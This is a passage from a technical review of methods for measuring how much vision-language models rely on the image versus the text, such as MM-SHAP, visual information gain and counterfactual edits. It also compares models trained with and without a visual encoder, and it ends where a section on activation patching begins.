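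A text-only BERT trained on the same captions had a loss of 5.39 bits. The vision-and-language models had a lower loss than this with the image and a higher loss without it. Therefore, only part of the increase in loss from removing the image reflects the information it supplied. The rest arises because a model that has learned to rely on an image gets worse at predicting without one.

Removing only the boxes for the described object harmed the model's predictions surprisingly little compared with removing the whole image, partly because other boxes can show the same object. The usual measure of overlap divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. If a cup's box covers 10,000 pixels and lies inside a table's box of 200,000, the overlap is only 5%, so the table's box would stay in the input with the entire cup inside it. Frank and colleagues instead divided the shared area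 by the cup's own area, which gives 100%. When they removed more of the overlapping boxes, the model's predictions got worse.

Raw patches don't overlap, so blacking out the cup's patches removes the cup from ViLT's input, apart from shadows and reflections. The five models all had visual encoders, though. Only half of the method would transfer to ViLT, because ViLT learned to restore hidden words but has no object classes to predict for a hidden patch.

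### MM-SHAP and its text share

Measuring how much accuracy drops when an input is removed can miss that input's influence. Suppose a model wrongly says a cup is blue because the photograph shows a blue napkin beside it. The answer would probably also be wrong without the photograph, so removing it would not lower accuracy, even though the photograph determined the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank add a case in which the test misses the image's influence even though the model is correct. Shown a picture of a dog with a caption about a cat, the model rightly says that they don't match. It says the same when the picture is missing, so the picture appears to have no effect.

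Their method, MM-SHAP, therefore measures changes in the model's predicted score, right or wrong. It hides random subsets of the input, replacing words with BERT's mask token and setting squares of the image to black, and estimates a Shapley value φ for every word and every square. The text share is

$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I},\qquad \Phi_T=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{text}}|\varphi_j|,\qquad \Phi_I=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{image}}|\varphi_j|.$$

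Parcalabescu and Frank divide the image into squares larger than the models' own patches, using more squares for longer text to keep the two sequences similar in length. Most examples got 16 squares, each of which would cover nine of ViLT's patches on a 384-by-384-pixel image. They black out squares before any encoder runs, so no neighbouring vector can preserve what those squares showed. Testing every subset of p tokens would take 2^p runs, so their program samples 2p + 1 subsets, or about 80 for a typical caption.

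The tests covered LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF, a model that encodes image and text separately before joining them. The table gives the text share, in percent, for three tasks: matching photographs with captions, answering questions, and VALSE, a benchmark that changes one phrase in a caption so that the caption no longer fits the picture. The VALSE column uses the original captions.

| Model | Correct captions | Random captions | VQA v2.0 | VALSE |
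|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 35.5 | 62.8 | 51.5 | 41.9 |
| CLIP | 50.3 | 52.9 | – | 50.7 |
| ALBEF, tuned for image retrieval | 63.4 | 54.3 | – | 60.9 |
| ALBEF, tuned for question answering | 64.1 | 62.8 | 66.7 | 62.4 |

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that models differ in which input they favour, and that earlier work was wrong to find one preference in all of them. Results for LXMERT had conflicted. The test with hidden words and boxes suggested that it relied on vision, but in another test it lost more accuracy when the question was replaced with a random one (41.6) than when the image was (32.5). The claim that LXMERT relies on vision is too broad, because in the table its preference changes with the task, and replacing correct captions with random ones shifts its text share by 27 points.

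The shares were nearly unrelated to accuracy, with correlations of about 0.02 for most models and tests on VALSE. One version of ALBEF labelled every caption as wrong, and MM-SHAP still gave it a text share of about 62%. MM-SHAP was designed to be independent of accuracy, but this also makes its shares hard to check.

Hasić and colleagues later tested MM-SHAP on classifiers for which the relevant input was known. They trained the classifiers on top of Gemma 3 4B, an encoder-based transformer, using pictures of digits paired with text records that contained an unrelated number. One classifier had to name the digit in the picture, and another had to report the number in the text. MM-SHAP attributed 55.0% of the image classifier's output to the text, compared with 64.6% for the text classifier. It identified the correct input for 97% of examples with the text classifier, but for only 28% with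 the image classifier.

So completely reversing what the task required moved the share by less than 10 points. The absolute values in the formula are a plausible cause. Suppose one image square has a true value of 0.8, while the other 15 squares and all 16 words each disturb the score by 0.02, up or down. These disturbances would largely cancel if they kept their signs, but the formula adds their absolute values, so the text gets 0.32 out of 1.42, or 23%, without contributing anything useful. Parcalabescu and Frank report that sampling more subsets barely changes averages over a dataset, so sampling error may not be the main source of such disturbances. Masking a word can also disturb a model simply because the sentence now looks odd.

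InterSHAP, which scores each input as a whole, gave the image 91.2% and 2.0% on the same two classifiers. This suggests that adding up token scores causes the problem. The check used artificial digits and comes from the developers of a competing method, but it is a strong reason not to read a text share of 60% as "mostly text".

### Longer answers, and pairs of words and patches

A model that writes its answer gives every input token a separate Shapley value for each word it produces. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, put these values on a common scale and average them over the T output tokens:

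$$r_j^t=\frac{\varphi_j^t}{\sum_i|\varphi_i^t|},\qquad \varphi_j=\frac1T\sum_t r_j^t.$$

They then compute the text share as before. The prompts were longer than captions, so the image usually got 36 squares. The average keeps the signs, so a square with +0.2 for "red" and −0.2 for "cup" gets no credit, even though it affected both words.

In tests of four models, each with 7 billion parameters and a visual encoder, the text contributed more than the image on every task. The image contributed significantly more when the models explained an answer than when they gave it, especially when the explanation came before the answer. This fits the idea that a short answer can rely on a language prior while an explanation has to mention what is in the picture. Comparing the image's shares for the answer and the explanation within the same model is safer than interpreting either share alone, though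 the explanation and the answer still differ in length and prompt.

MM-SHAP gives each token a single score, so it can't show that the word "cup" and the cup's patches matter only in combination. FixLIP (Baniecki et al., 2025), the method with the adjustable masking weight, scores pairs of tokens instead. A positive score for "cup" and a patch means keeping both raises the match between caption and photograph by more than the sum of their separate effects. One could compute the same scores for ViLT, but more slowly, because it lacks CLIP's separate image and text networks.

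### Visual information gain

Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, provide the most direct evidence from altered inputs about encoder-free models. Their measure compares how well a model predicts the same text with three versions of the image:

1. the real image;
2. the real image with its 32-by-32-pixel squares in random order;
3. a plain grey image of the same size, which takes up the same token positions.

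For each version they compute the loss, which is the average of −ln p over the text tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The unit is the nat. The differences between the losses are

$$\mathrm{VIG}_{\text{global}}=\mathcal L_{\text{grey}}-\mathcal L_{\text{shuffled}},\qquad \mathrm{VIG}_{\text{layout}}=\mathcal L_{\text{shuffled}}-\mathcal L_{\text{real}},$$

and they add up to the total gain, the grey-image loss minus the real-image loss.

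Shuffling the squares of the red cup photograph preserves the amount of red and the texture of the tablecloth, but not which red squares belong together. The model can still use global information when the squares are shuffled, but it needs their original arrangement to use layout information. Reading text in the image depends on layout, because a word's letters must be in the right order.

In the earlier cup example, the total gain corresponds to the drop from 0.9 to 0.6 when the photograph is removed from the complete input. This measure credits the image with its entire interaction with the text. It doesn't produce a modality share because it doesn't include a run without the text. It also doesn't rank patches.

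Ge and colleagues trained encoder-free models with 158 million to 1.04 billion parameters, using one linear projection for the patches. For comparison, they put a frozen, pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder (a later relative of CLIP) in front of the same shared transformer, with the same data. On images of documents, the 323-million-parameter version gave these losses after 40 billion training tokens:

| Image shown | No encoder | Frozen encoder |
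|---|---|---|
| Grey | 1.62 | 1.75 |
| Shuffled | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Real | 1.52 | 0.92 |
| *Global information* | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| *Layout information* | 0.06 | 0.70 |

Without an encoder, the real page lowers the loss by 0.10 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token rises by a factor of only about 1.1. With the encoder, the loss falls by 0.83 nats and the factor is about 2.3. The encoder-free model has learned almost nothing about reading, although its training loss did not show this. Between 1 and 40 billion tokens, its loss on documents fell from 2.35 to 1.52 because it was learning what such text usually contains. Throughout that period, replacing the page with grey never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats.

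Replacing the page with a grey image also reduced accuracy much less for the model without an encoder than for the model with one. For digits in answers about documents, the model without an encoder ranked the correct token first 69.6% of the time with the real page and 66.2% with a grey one. The model with an encoder did so 89.9% and 62.4% of the time. Models can score well with a grey page because they still receive the question and the answer up to that point, which often narrow down the next digit.

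Documents are an extreme case. The encoder-free model had 0.48 nats of layout information on charts, compared with 0.83 for the model with an encoder, and 0.23 on captions, compared with 0.73. Global information was already present after a billion training tokens, while layout information began near zero and grew slowly. Early in training, such a model may therefore answer "red" because the photograph contains a lot of red, when it can barely tell whether the red belongs to the cup or the napkin.

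### Equal loss, different use of the image

Ge and colleagues also trained two copies of the 158-million-parameter model that differed in batch size, the number of sequences processed before each update of the weights. One used 128 and the other 512. Their overall losses on image-text data were 1.433 and 1.432, which would normally count as a tie. On captions, the three versions of the image separated them:

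| Batch size | Grey | Shuffled | Real | Global | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.36 | 3.01 | 2.75 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 512 | 3.48 | 2.96 | 2.77 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

The large-batch model gets more information from the individual image squares and less from their arrangement. Its layout information was lower on all six image types, and on captions, documents and screenshots the difference was larger than the variation between two training runs with different random seeds. When the models predicted screen coordinates for a mouse click, the large-batch model got 39.5% of the leading digits right, and the other model got 44.6%. Two models with equal losses may therefore produce different attributions.

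The table also shows why the total gain can mislead about how much a model gets from the image. The gain is larger for the large-batch model (0.72 nats) than for the small-batch model (0.61) because the large-batch model has a higher loss with the grey image. Its loss with the real image is no better.

Ge and colleagues advise against using raw total gain to compare models, because a high value can mean that a model gets a lot out of the image or that it predicts badly without one. The text-only BERT comparison of 2021 had already shown the same effect. In the document table, the encoder-based model predicts worse than the encoder-free one when the page is grey (1.75 against 1.62), which adds 0.13 nats to its total gain.

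Ge and colleagues get around the problem by comparing layout information. With shuffled images, the losses of the models with and without the encoder differ by at most 0.04 nats on five of the six image types. On charts, the encoder-based model's loss is 0.09 nats higher. If the shuffled losses are equal, the encoder-based model's lead in layout information must equal its advantage in loss with real images. On documents, the lead is 0.63 nats and the advantage is 0.60. They conclude that the encoder adds layout information, above all the ability to read.

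This arithmetic is sound for the net advantage, but it is a less secure description of what the encoder does, because shuffling affects the two models differently. The 32-pixel squares are exactly the encoder-free model's patches, so shuffling moves its visual tokens without changing their content. The encoder has to process a scrambled picture unlike anything in its training, and it may produce distorted vectors. The losses could therefore be equal because the encoder extracts more from each square but the scrambling spoils part of what it extracts.

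### Trying to do without the pretrained encoder

Ge and colleagues tested three changes that need less compute, but none taught models with 158 million parameters to read, at least within the training budget. At that size, two ordinary encoder-free runs reached 0.04 nats of layout information on documents after 20 billion tokens, while the frozen encoder gave 0.60.

- Nearly doubling the amount of document text in the training mix left the figure at 0.04. The extra text came from showing the same documents more often.
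- Patches of 16 pixels instead of 32 lowered it to 0.01. Smaller patches use four times as many tokens per image, so the model saw about a third as many images for the same number of tokens.
- An encoder with SigLIP 2's architecture but random starting weights reached 0.007 after 8 billion tokens, when the ordinary encoder-free model had 0.018.

A larger model didn't help with documents either. After 40 billion tokens, layout information was between 0.04 and 0.07 nats at all four model sizes. Over this stretch of training, the advantage seems to come from what SigLIP 2 had already learned, not from the extra layers in front. But the run with random weights was short, and SigLIP 2 was trained on 40 billion image-text examples, so it is unclear what the same architecture would learn with much more data.

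### Public models

The measure needs only losses, so Ge and colleagues could apply it to 19 released checkpoints. Models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers divided each model's total loss by the same token count. The table shows some of the results on documents.

| Model | Encoder | Visual tokens per page | Loss with the real page | Layout information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, pretrained | No | 259 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
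| Gemma 4 12B, pretrained | No | 1,082 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 12B, instruction-tuned | No | 259 | 1.17 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 12B, instruction-tuned | No | 1,082 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| NEO-9B | No | 768 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Mono-InternVL-2B | No | 3,288 | 1.16 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, instruction-tuned | Yes | 259 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 768 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| InternVL3-8B | Yes | 3,288 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
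| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Yes | 576 | 1.42 | 0.19 |

Gemma 4 12B has 0.53 to 0.76 nats of layout information, depending on the release, the prompt format and the number of visual tokens. This overlaps with the range for recent encoder-based models, 0.65 to 0.82 nats, so encoder-free designs are not inherently limited to the near-zero values of the small models. LLaVA-1.5 shows that an old encoder doesn't guarantee good reading.

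The ability grew during training. Mono-InternVL-2B rose from 0.27 nats after its first stage of visual training to 0.72 in the final model, and NEO-9B rose from 0.35 to 0.60. The training data and the set of trainable weights changed between stages, so we can't identify the cause from these figures. Possible causes include the pretrained language models that both started from and the several hundred million image-text examples.

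With about 260 visual tokens each, the encoder-based Gemma 4 26B-A4B leads the encoder-free 12B by 0.20 nats. Ge and colleagues note that this agrees with Google DeepMind's results on document reading at low resolution, and that the models also differ in size. Some caution is warranted because the two models have almost the same loss with the real page, 1.18 and 1.17. The 26B model's lead comes from its higher loss on shuffled pages, about 2.00 against 1.79.

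The same thing happens within Gemma 4 12B. At 259 tokens, the instruction-tuned release has more layout information than the pretrained one, yet it predicts the text worse with the page in view. A model that is poor at guessing the text can gain more from reading it. The small models could be compared because their shuffled losses were equal, but that isn't true here. Ge and colleagues also warn against comparing loss levels between released models, because their training text differs. These figures therefore don't refute the lead, but they leave open whether it reflects better reading or weaker guessing. The overlap between the two families is a safer conclusion than any ranking of individual models.

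### What replaces the image

Neither a grey rectangle nor a scrambled page looks like the images these models trained on. Ge and colleagues therefore repeated the measurements with other replacements. The encoder-based model stayed ahead in total gain when they used another image of the same type, but the amounts changed:

- On captions, the wrong picture cost the encoder-based model 2.09 nats, against 1.49 for grey. A model that uses its image can be misled by a false one.
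- On charts, the wrong picture cost the 323-million-parameter encoder-free model only 0.47 nats, against 0.69 for grey. Some of what it gets from a chart must be common to charts in general.

The effect of shuffling also depends on the size of the squares. With 128-pixel squares, which keep words and phrases intact, the encoder-based model lost 0.42 nats on documents instead of 0.70. With squares smaller than a patch, shuffling also changes what each patch contains, so it no longer separates global information from layout information. On screenshots, the encoder-free model lost 0.09 nats with 8-pixel squares, more than twice what it lost when the image was removed.

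The shuffle moves the same 32-pixel squares for every public model, but Gemma 4 12B resizes the image and cuts it into 48-pixel patches, so one patch can contain pieces of several squares. Its layout figure therefore probably includes some damage to the contents of patches, which makes the comparison with the small encoder-free models less exact. With 128-pixel squares, the mismatch should matter less, but Gemma 4 12B's loss still rises by 0.28 nats, while the small models' loss rises by 0.03 to 0.05.

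The measure also averages over text outside the answer. With the encoder, 85% of the total gain on screenshots falls on the question tokens, because the questions quote words on the screen. Similarly, a photograph of a cup makes the question "What colour is the cup?" more predictable. Finding out what drove the answer "red" requires computing the losses on the answer tokens alone.

### Edits that change the answer

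Counterfactual modality attribution, the method Hasić and colleagues used in the X-ray example, replaces inputs with realistic alternatives. An image generator adds noise to part of the image and reconstructs it slightly differently, while a text generator replaces whole lines or sentences. The method prioritises candidates that lower the classifier's score for its original answer. It accepts a pair of edits only if the answer changes and stays changed after further small reconstructions of the image.

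On the digit classifiers, the method gave the image 87.7% of the credit when the task needed only the image and 4.8% when it needed only the text. InterSHAP picked the right input just as well, so that didn't require realistic edits. The advantage of realistic edits is that they show which part of the image mattered. Hasić and colleagues trained other classifiers to rely on a tiny marker in the corner of digit pictures or a hospital marker printed on X-rays. The edited areas overlapped almost perfectly with the digit marker (0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1) and well with the hospital marker (0.84). The best competing methods scored 0.56 and 0.15.

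They also tested a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases with five answer options. The text's average share rose from 29.8% with the shortest case descriptions to 52.7% with the longest, while the image's fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. The trend is plausible, but nobody knows the true shares for these cases.

Generating the edits takes 45 to 71 seconds per input, and the result depends on which edits the search finds. The classifier's scores guide the text generator as it proposes changes. For images, the scores only help choose which candidates to keep, both while the generator is restoring them and at the end, and Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that this can affect the outcome. A successful edit also shows only one way to change the answer. For example, making the cup green could change the answer from "red" to "green", but so could changing the question to ask about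 a green plate.

The method needs no access to weights or gradients, so it could run on Gemma 4 12B without changes. It does need scores for a fixed set of answers, so a question about the cup would have to include "red", "green" and other colours as choices.

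## Training the same model with and without an encoder

Gemma 4 12B differs from the other Gemma 4 models in size as well as in having no encoder. The frozen SigLIP 2 encoder that Ge and colleagues used had already been trained. A difference between such models can therefore come from the architecture or from the training. To separate the two, researchers have to train both designs on the same data with the same amount of computation. Three studies did this, and their results seem at first to conflict.

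### Everything trained from scratch

In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters. In one design, a linear projection feeds patches of 14 by 14 pixels directly into the shared transformer. In the other, a vision transformer built like CLIP's processes the patches first. This encoder starts from random weights, like the rest of the model, so it adds layers but no prior training on images.

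They compared the designs through scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small training runs:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

L is an average of the losses on captions, on web documents that mix text with images, and on plain text. N is the number of parameters in the shared transformer, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became.

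As training compute C, measured in FLOPs (arithmetic operations), increased, the loss fell at almost the same rate for both designs, in proportion to C^−0.0492 without an encoder and C^−0.0494 with one. The encoder-free models performed slightly better at small sizes and equally well at larger ones. They also trained faster and used less memory. Shukor and colleagues concluded that a separate encoder has no inherent advantage.

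Shukor and colleagues also tried starting an encoder-free model from a language model trained on more than two trillion tokens, much as EVE started from Vicuna. They found that a model trained from scratch caught up if it trained for longer. On this evidence, the advantage of starting an encoder-free model from a language model is temporary.

### A pretrained encoder and a predicted crossover

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* tests a pretrained encoder, as most encoders in use are. The team built shared transformers in 11 sizes, from 1.1 to 44 billion parameters, and trained them with and without a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder of about 400 million parameters. The transformers are sparse, like Inkling-Small, with 256 experts per layer. Each token uses eight of these, plus one expert that every token uses. The encoder-free version takes its patch projection from Gemma 4 12B.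 Both versions receive the same pixels and turn each 32-by-32-pixel square into one visual token.

On plain text, the two versions had nearly the same loss at every budget. This suggests that differences on images come from how the image enters the model. On text that accompanies images, the encoder-free version had a higher loss at every budget. At the largest budget, 10²¹ FLOPs, it needed about 1.6 times as much compute as the version with an encoder to reach the same loss.

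But its loss was also falling faster. The fitted curves have the form

$$L=E+K\,C^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=0.378\ \text{without an encoder},\quad \gamma=0.300\ \text{with one}.$$

The team assumed that E is the same for both designs, so only the part of the loss above E differs. At 10²¹ FLOPs, a compute ratio of 1.6 means this part was about 15% larger without the encoder. The ratio of the two designs' losses above E shrinks as C^−0.078, or by about 5% with each doubling of compute. The curves therefore meet after about 2.6 doublings, at 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The team gives an 80% interval of 4.2 × 10²¹ to 1.0 × 10²² FLOPs.

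No model in the study was trained at that budget. The prediction extrapolates six times beyond the largest measurement, but the team tested the method only 2.5 times beyond the fitted data, where errors were up to about 2%. The interval accounts for noise in the fits but not for errors in their assumptions. One assumption is that the encoder stays at 400 million parameters while the rest of the model grows, so developers who also enlarge the encoder may see a different crossover. For developers who train a smaller model on five times the optimal number of tokens to get good answers from it, the expected crossover is at about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs.

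The crossover also depends on the task. The curves predict that encoder-free models will catch up first on science and mathematics problems, where the images are mostly symbols and simple diagrams. They will catch up next on charts, and much later on screenshots, text recognition and captions, according to the same curves. This order fits Ge and colleagues' finding that an encoder mainly adds layout information and helps less on charts than on documents.

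Benchmark scores show a similar trend. After about 100 billion training tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 51.9 across 11 benchmarks with the encoder and 40.5 without it. The 33-billion-parameter model averaged 57.7 with the encoder and 51.2 without it.

### What the shared layers do instead

The same study found that, at equal loss, the shared layers of the encoder-free models do about 1.25 times as much computation per token as those of the encoder-based models. These layers seem to do extra processing when there is no encoder.

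The first sign of this work appears in the training loss on image-related text, which falls smoothly with an encoder but, without one, falls slowly at first and then drops sharply. In the 8-billion-parameter model without an encoder, visual tokens' share of attention at layer 12 rose from 0.217 before the drop to 0.645 after it, close to the share in the encoder-based model.

The team's explanation starts from the training objective, which scores only the predicted text, so a patch can receive a learning signal only when a text token attends to it. Early in training, the patch vectors carry little useful information, so the text tokens mostly don't attend to them and the model learns little about images. Learning speeds up once the vectors are useful enough for the text tokens to attend to them more. This is a hypothesis, since two snapshots can't show whether the change in attention caused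 the drop or followed it. Still, a heat map from a checkpoint before the drop would describe a model that hardly uses its image.

The second measurement uses cosine similarity (1 means the vectors point in the same direction) to compare each token's vector in every layer with its vector at the first layer's input. Visual tokens move away from their starting vectors much earlier in encoder-free models than in encoder-based ones, while text tokens behave almost the same in both. The team calls the shallow layers an implicit stage of visual encoding, an idea that researchers have since tested by intervening on released models. Cosine similarity shows only that the vectors changed, and the change could include information from elsewhere in the sequence.

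The third measurement covers the experts. For each layer, the team compares the busiest expert with an even division of the work:

$$\mathrm{MaxVio}=\frac{\text{load of the busiest expert}}{\text{load per expert if evenly divided}}-1.$$

In the four largest sizes, MaxVio was consistently higher for visual tokens without an encoder, but the two designs matched for text tokens. So the patches concentrate on fewer experts, as they would if some experts had taken over the encoder's role. MaxVio doesn't measure whether text tokens use the same busy experts, but Shukor and colleagues found that experts in their own sparse encoder-free models tend to specialise in images or text, most clearly in the early and last layers.

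In the last comparison, the team changed the attention mask. An encoder lets all patches of an image exchange information, and the team's encoder-free models originally did too. When the team retrained them with a causal mask, the models needed on average 1% more compute to reach the same loss on image-related text, though the gap grew with the compute budget.

### Taking the encoder apart

An encoder can help a model in several ways, and removing it takes them all away at once. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) separates three factors. The visual prior is what the encoder learned before it was added to the model. Dedicated vision capacity is the set of parameters that only visual tokens use. Placement is whether those parameters come before or after the fusion boundary.

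| Design | Visual prior | Dedicated vision capacity | Capacity placed before fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh encoder | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fully shared | No | No | No |
| In-fusion | No | Yes | No |

Brown and colleagues call only the fully shared design "encoder-free". In-fusion models also have no encoder, because their patches are processed with the text from the first shared layer. However, they reserve some weights in the shared layers for visual tokens, as Mono-InternVL and EVEv2 do.

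All four designs used dense transformers trained from scratch, in which every token uses the same feed-forward networks unless the design requires otherwise. The designs had equal lifetime compute, including any encoder pretraining. After the same instruction tuning, each model answered questions from 16 visual benchmarks.

Pretraining the encoder made little difference. With a 1.7-billion-parameter transformer, a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder trained from scratch scored 49.0, and four encoders pretrained in different ways scored between 47.2 and 49.3. Pretraining didn't help even when Brown and colleagues didn't count it toward the training budget. Longer pretraining raised the encoder's accuracy at recognising ImageNet objects from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the finished model's average on the visual benchmarks fell from 43.2 to 41.6. With an encoder trained from scratch and the same multimodal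 training, the model averaged 43.5.

The pretrained encoders in this test were trained only on images that the multimodal training also used. The result doesn't show that a public encoder such as SigLIP 2 is useless, because SigLIP 2 was trained on a far larger collection.

### Parameters for vision alone

The fully shared design performed worse than the one with a fresh encoder. It also has 0.4 billion fewer parameters, so Brown and colleagues added that many to its shared layers, then tried adding them elsewhere. All models in the next table used 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

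| Design | Added parameters | Average, 16 benchmarks | Text and charts in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh encoder | 0.4B, vision only | 44.4 | 38.2 |
| Fully shared | None | 39.0 | 25.2 |
| Fully shared, wider | 0.4B, all tokens | 38.6 | 29.3 |
| Fully shared, deeper | 0.4B, all tokens | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| Extra branch in layers 1–8 | 0.4B, all tokens | 42.3 | 30.8 |
| Extra branch in layers 1–8 | 0.4B, vision only | 45.0 | 36.0 |
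| Extra branch in all 28 layers | 0.4B, vision only | 39.4 | 31.3 |
| Extra branch in layers 21–28 | 0.4B, vision only | 35.1 | 23.3 |

Enlarging the shared transformer improved scores on text-only tasks but didn't help with images at this budget. Adding the same number of parameters to the first eight layers, for use by visual tokens only, matched the encoder. Adding them to the last eight layers instead made the model worse than adding none.

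The branches work by addition. If h is a token's vector, N the normalization and F the shared feed-forward network, an in-fusion layer computes

$$h_i'=h_i+F(N(h_i))+m_i\,\Delta F(N(h_i)),$$

where m is 1 for a visual token and 0 for a text token. The patch with the cup's handle passes through both F and ΔF, while the word "cup" passes through F alone. In the full version, the matrices for queries, keys, values and attention outputs get vision-only additions in the same way. Brown and colleagues suspect that visual tokens gain most from such processing while they are still close to raw pixels.

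The last column of the table deserves more weight than the average, because a model can earn much of the average from the questions alone. Brown and colleagues trained a model of the same size on text only and gave it blank images during instruction tuning and testing, and it still averaged 28.0. On the four benchmarks labelled "vision-centric", this model scored 43.5, against 46.5 for the model with a fresh encoder. On text and charts it scored 3.7. Language priors contribute least to that category, where the encoder's lead is also largest.

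Dedicated capacity is an efficient way to get these gains, but a larger shared model can also achieve them. When Brown and colleagues matched models on training tokens instead of compute, a fully shared model with 0.8 billion extra parameters, twice the encoder's size, scored 44.4, about the same as the 44.2 of the model with an encoder. The shared model used about a third more compute.

A four-layer patch network like the one in Inkling-Small also matched the encoder when it compressed 640-by-640-pixel images into the same 256 tokens; both scored 40.2. The encoder received only 224 by 224 pixels in that comparison, about an eighth as many. At 224 pixels, the patch network did worse than a plain linear projection. Thinking Machines Lab has since gone back to a separate encoder in Inkling 2 Small, which uses one with 292 million parameters.

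The advantage of dedicated capacity grew when Brown and colleagues started from a trained language model, which is also how EVE and Mono-InternVL were built. The fully shared model scored 39.8, the fresh encoder 48.6 and in-fusion 50.1. Brown and colleagues also tried EVEv2's approach of giving visual tokens a complete second set of weights. Separate weights in the first eight layers scored 48.5, but separate weights in all layers scored 43.3. Many of EVEv2's visual parameters may therefore be in layers where they help little, though EVEv2 was trained differently.

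Brown and colleagues also measured how much each layer changes the visual tokens. In the in-fusion models, most of the change happens in the eight layers with vision-only weights. In the fully shared model, it continues through shared layers 4 to 13. Both results are consistent with the earlier study's finding that visual processing happens early, although it has no clear end in the model without vision-only weights.

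### Where the studies clash

| | Shukor and colleagues | *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Fresh | Pretrained | Both kinds |
| Shared transformer in the comparison | Dense | Sparse | Dense |
| Main measure | Loss averaged over captions, mixed documents and text | Loss on text that accompanies images | Answers to questions about images |
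| Result for shared weights without an encoder | Level | Behind, but predicted to catch up | Behind at every size measured |

The first and third studies both trained encoders from scratch but got different results. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the encoder's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Shukor and colleagues had tried a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the main rate for the encoder, but never the full rate. When Brown and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with its encoder at a hundredth of the main rate, its average score fell from 36.3 to 31.2, close to the 31.0 they got with no encoder.

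Brown and colleagues also attribute the different results to the averaged loss. An encoder can't improve the prediction of plain text, so averaging dilutes its effect. In one of their comparisons, two models had the same averaged loss, but the one with the encoder scored 4.8 points higher on the visual benchmarks. A third difference is that Shukor and colleagues used captions from the web, while Brown and colleagues had a model write new ones. When Brown and colleagues combined web captions with the low learning rate, the encoder-free models had the lower caption loss, as in the 2025 study.

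The learning rate is the stronger part of this explanation. Averaging can't fully explain the disagreement, because Shukor and colleagues also plotted the loss on captions separately and described the same overall pattern. Brown and colleagues tested their explanation on their own models without retraining the originals, and they say only that it may account for the disagreement.

The results appear to conflict more seriously with the predicted crossover, but they don't refute it. Brown and colleagues trained models with up to 3.1 × 10²² FLOPs, five times the predicted crossover, and the fully shared model still trailed, 49.1 to 54.6. However, the prediction counts only compute spent on multimodal data, which made up 30% of the training in the third study. That leaves about 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, near the top of the predicted interval. The second study also predicts a later crossover when models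 train for a long time relative to their size and when their image data consists of captions, and both were true of these models.

The results give little support to the idea that shared weights catch up with an encoder at larger budgets, but the question remains open. At 6.4 billion parameters, the gap between the models with and without an encoder stayed between 5.3 and 5.9 points while training became eight times longer. The gap was about the same in the second study, which kept the encoder at 0.4 billion parameters. In a separate series with 4 billion parameters, however, it narrowed from 6.8 points to 2.8.

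The result also depends on the test. Before instruction tuning, on a test of choosing a correct caption over a slightly altered one, the fully shared model scored 79.5% and the model with a fresh encoder scored 78.9%. Models without an encoder do worse mainly at reading text and charts.

None of the studies resolves a further tension between two findings. Shukor and colleagues found that sparse models do better when they learn which experts to use than when a fixed rule separates image from text. Brown and colleagues found that a fixed rule works better than sharing weights between the two. The difference may arise because Brown and colleagues added vision-only weights on top of shared ones, and only in early layers, but they leave sparse models to future work.

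### Can visual processing be isolated?

None of the three studies tests an attribution method, so the following is an inference from their designs. A researcher can isolate visual processing by its weights only if some parameters serve vision alone.

In an in-fusion model, a researcher could show the photograph of the red cup, set every vision-only addition to zero and ask for the colour again. If the answer changes from "red" to "blue", the change must have come through the visual tokens, because the weights for the words are the same. With text-only input, setting the additions to zero has no effect. Mono-InternVL and EVEv2 allow similar experiments, but their visual weights replace the textual ones instead of adding to them, so a researcher would have to substitute other weights for the visual ones.

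The result would still need careful interpretation, because nobody trained the model to run without its additions, and it may fail for reasons unrelated to the cup. The shared weights would also still process the patches, so the test would miss their part in recognising the cup.

ViLT and Gemma 4 12B have no such switch, because words and patches share every feed-forward network. A researcher can still change the computation at the patch positions and leave the word positions alone. This isolates the patch positions in the sequence, but it doesn't show which weights process the image.

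Sparse models fall in between. In Inkling-Small, one could count how often each expert processes patches and how often it processes words, then turn off the experts that process almost only patches. This would come close to switching off vision if the experts are as specialised as those Shukor and colleagues describe, but not if the experts that process the most patches also process many words.

Vision-only weights can still process information from the text if visual tokens attend to it. Brown and colleagues always put the image first and don't let visual tokens attend to later text, so the question can't influence what the vision-only weights compute. If the question came first, the cup's patches could attend to the word "colour" in the first layer, and from then on the vision-only weights would process vectors that already contain part of the question.

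## Intervening on internal activations

Although ViLT and Gemma 4 12B have no vision-only weights to switch off, each of their layers produces one vector per token. A researcher can overwrite any of these vectors, or stop one token from attending to another, while the model is computing its answer. If the answer changes, that vector or connection mattered. An attention map can't establish this because it only describes a run without interventions.

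### Patching and blocking

Activation patching replaces internal activations with those from another run. For the cup it takes three runs (the probabilities are invented):

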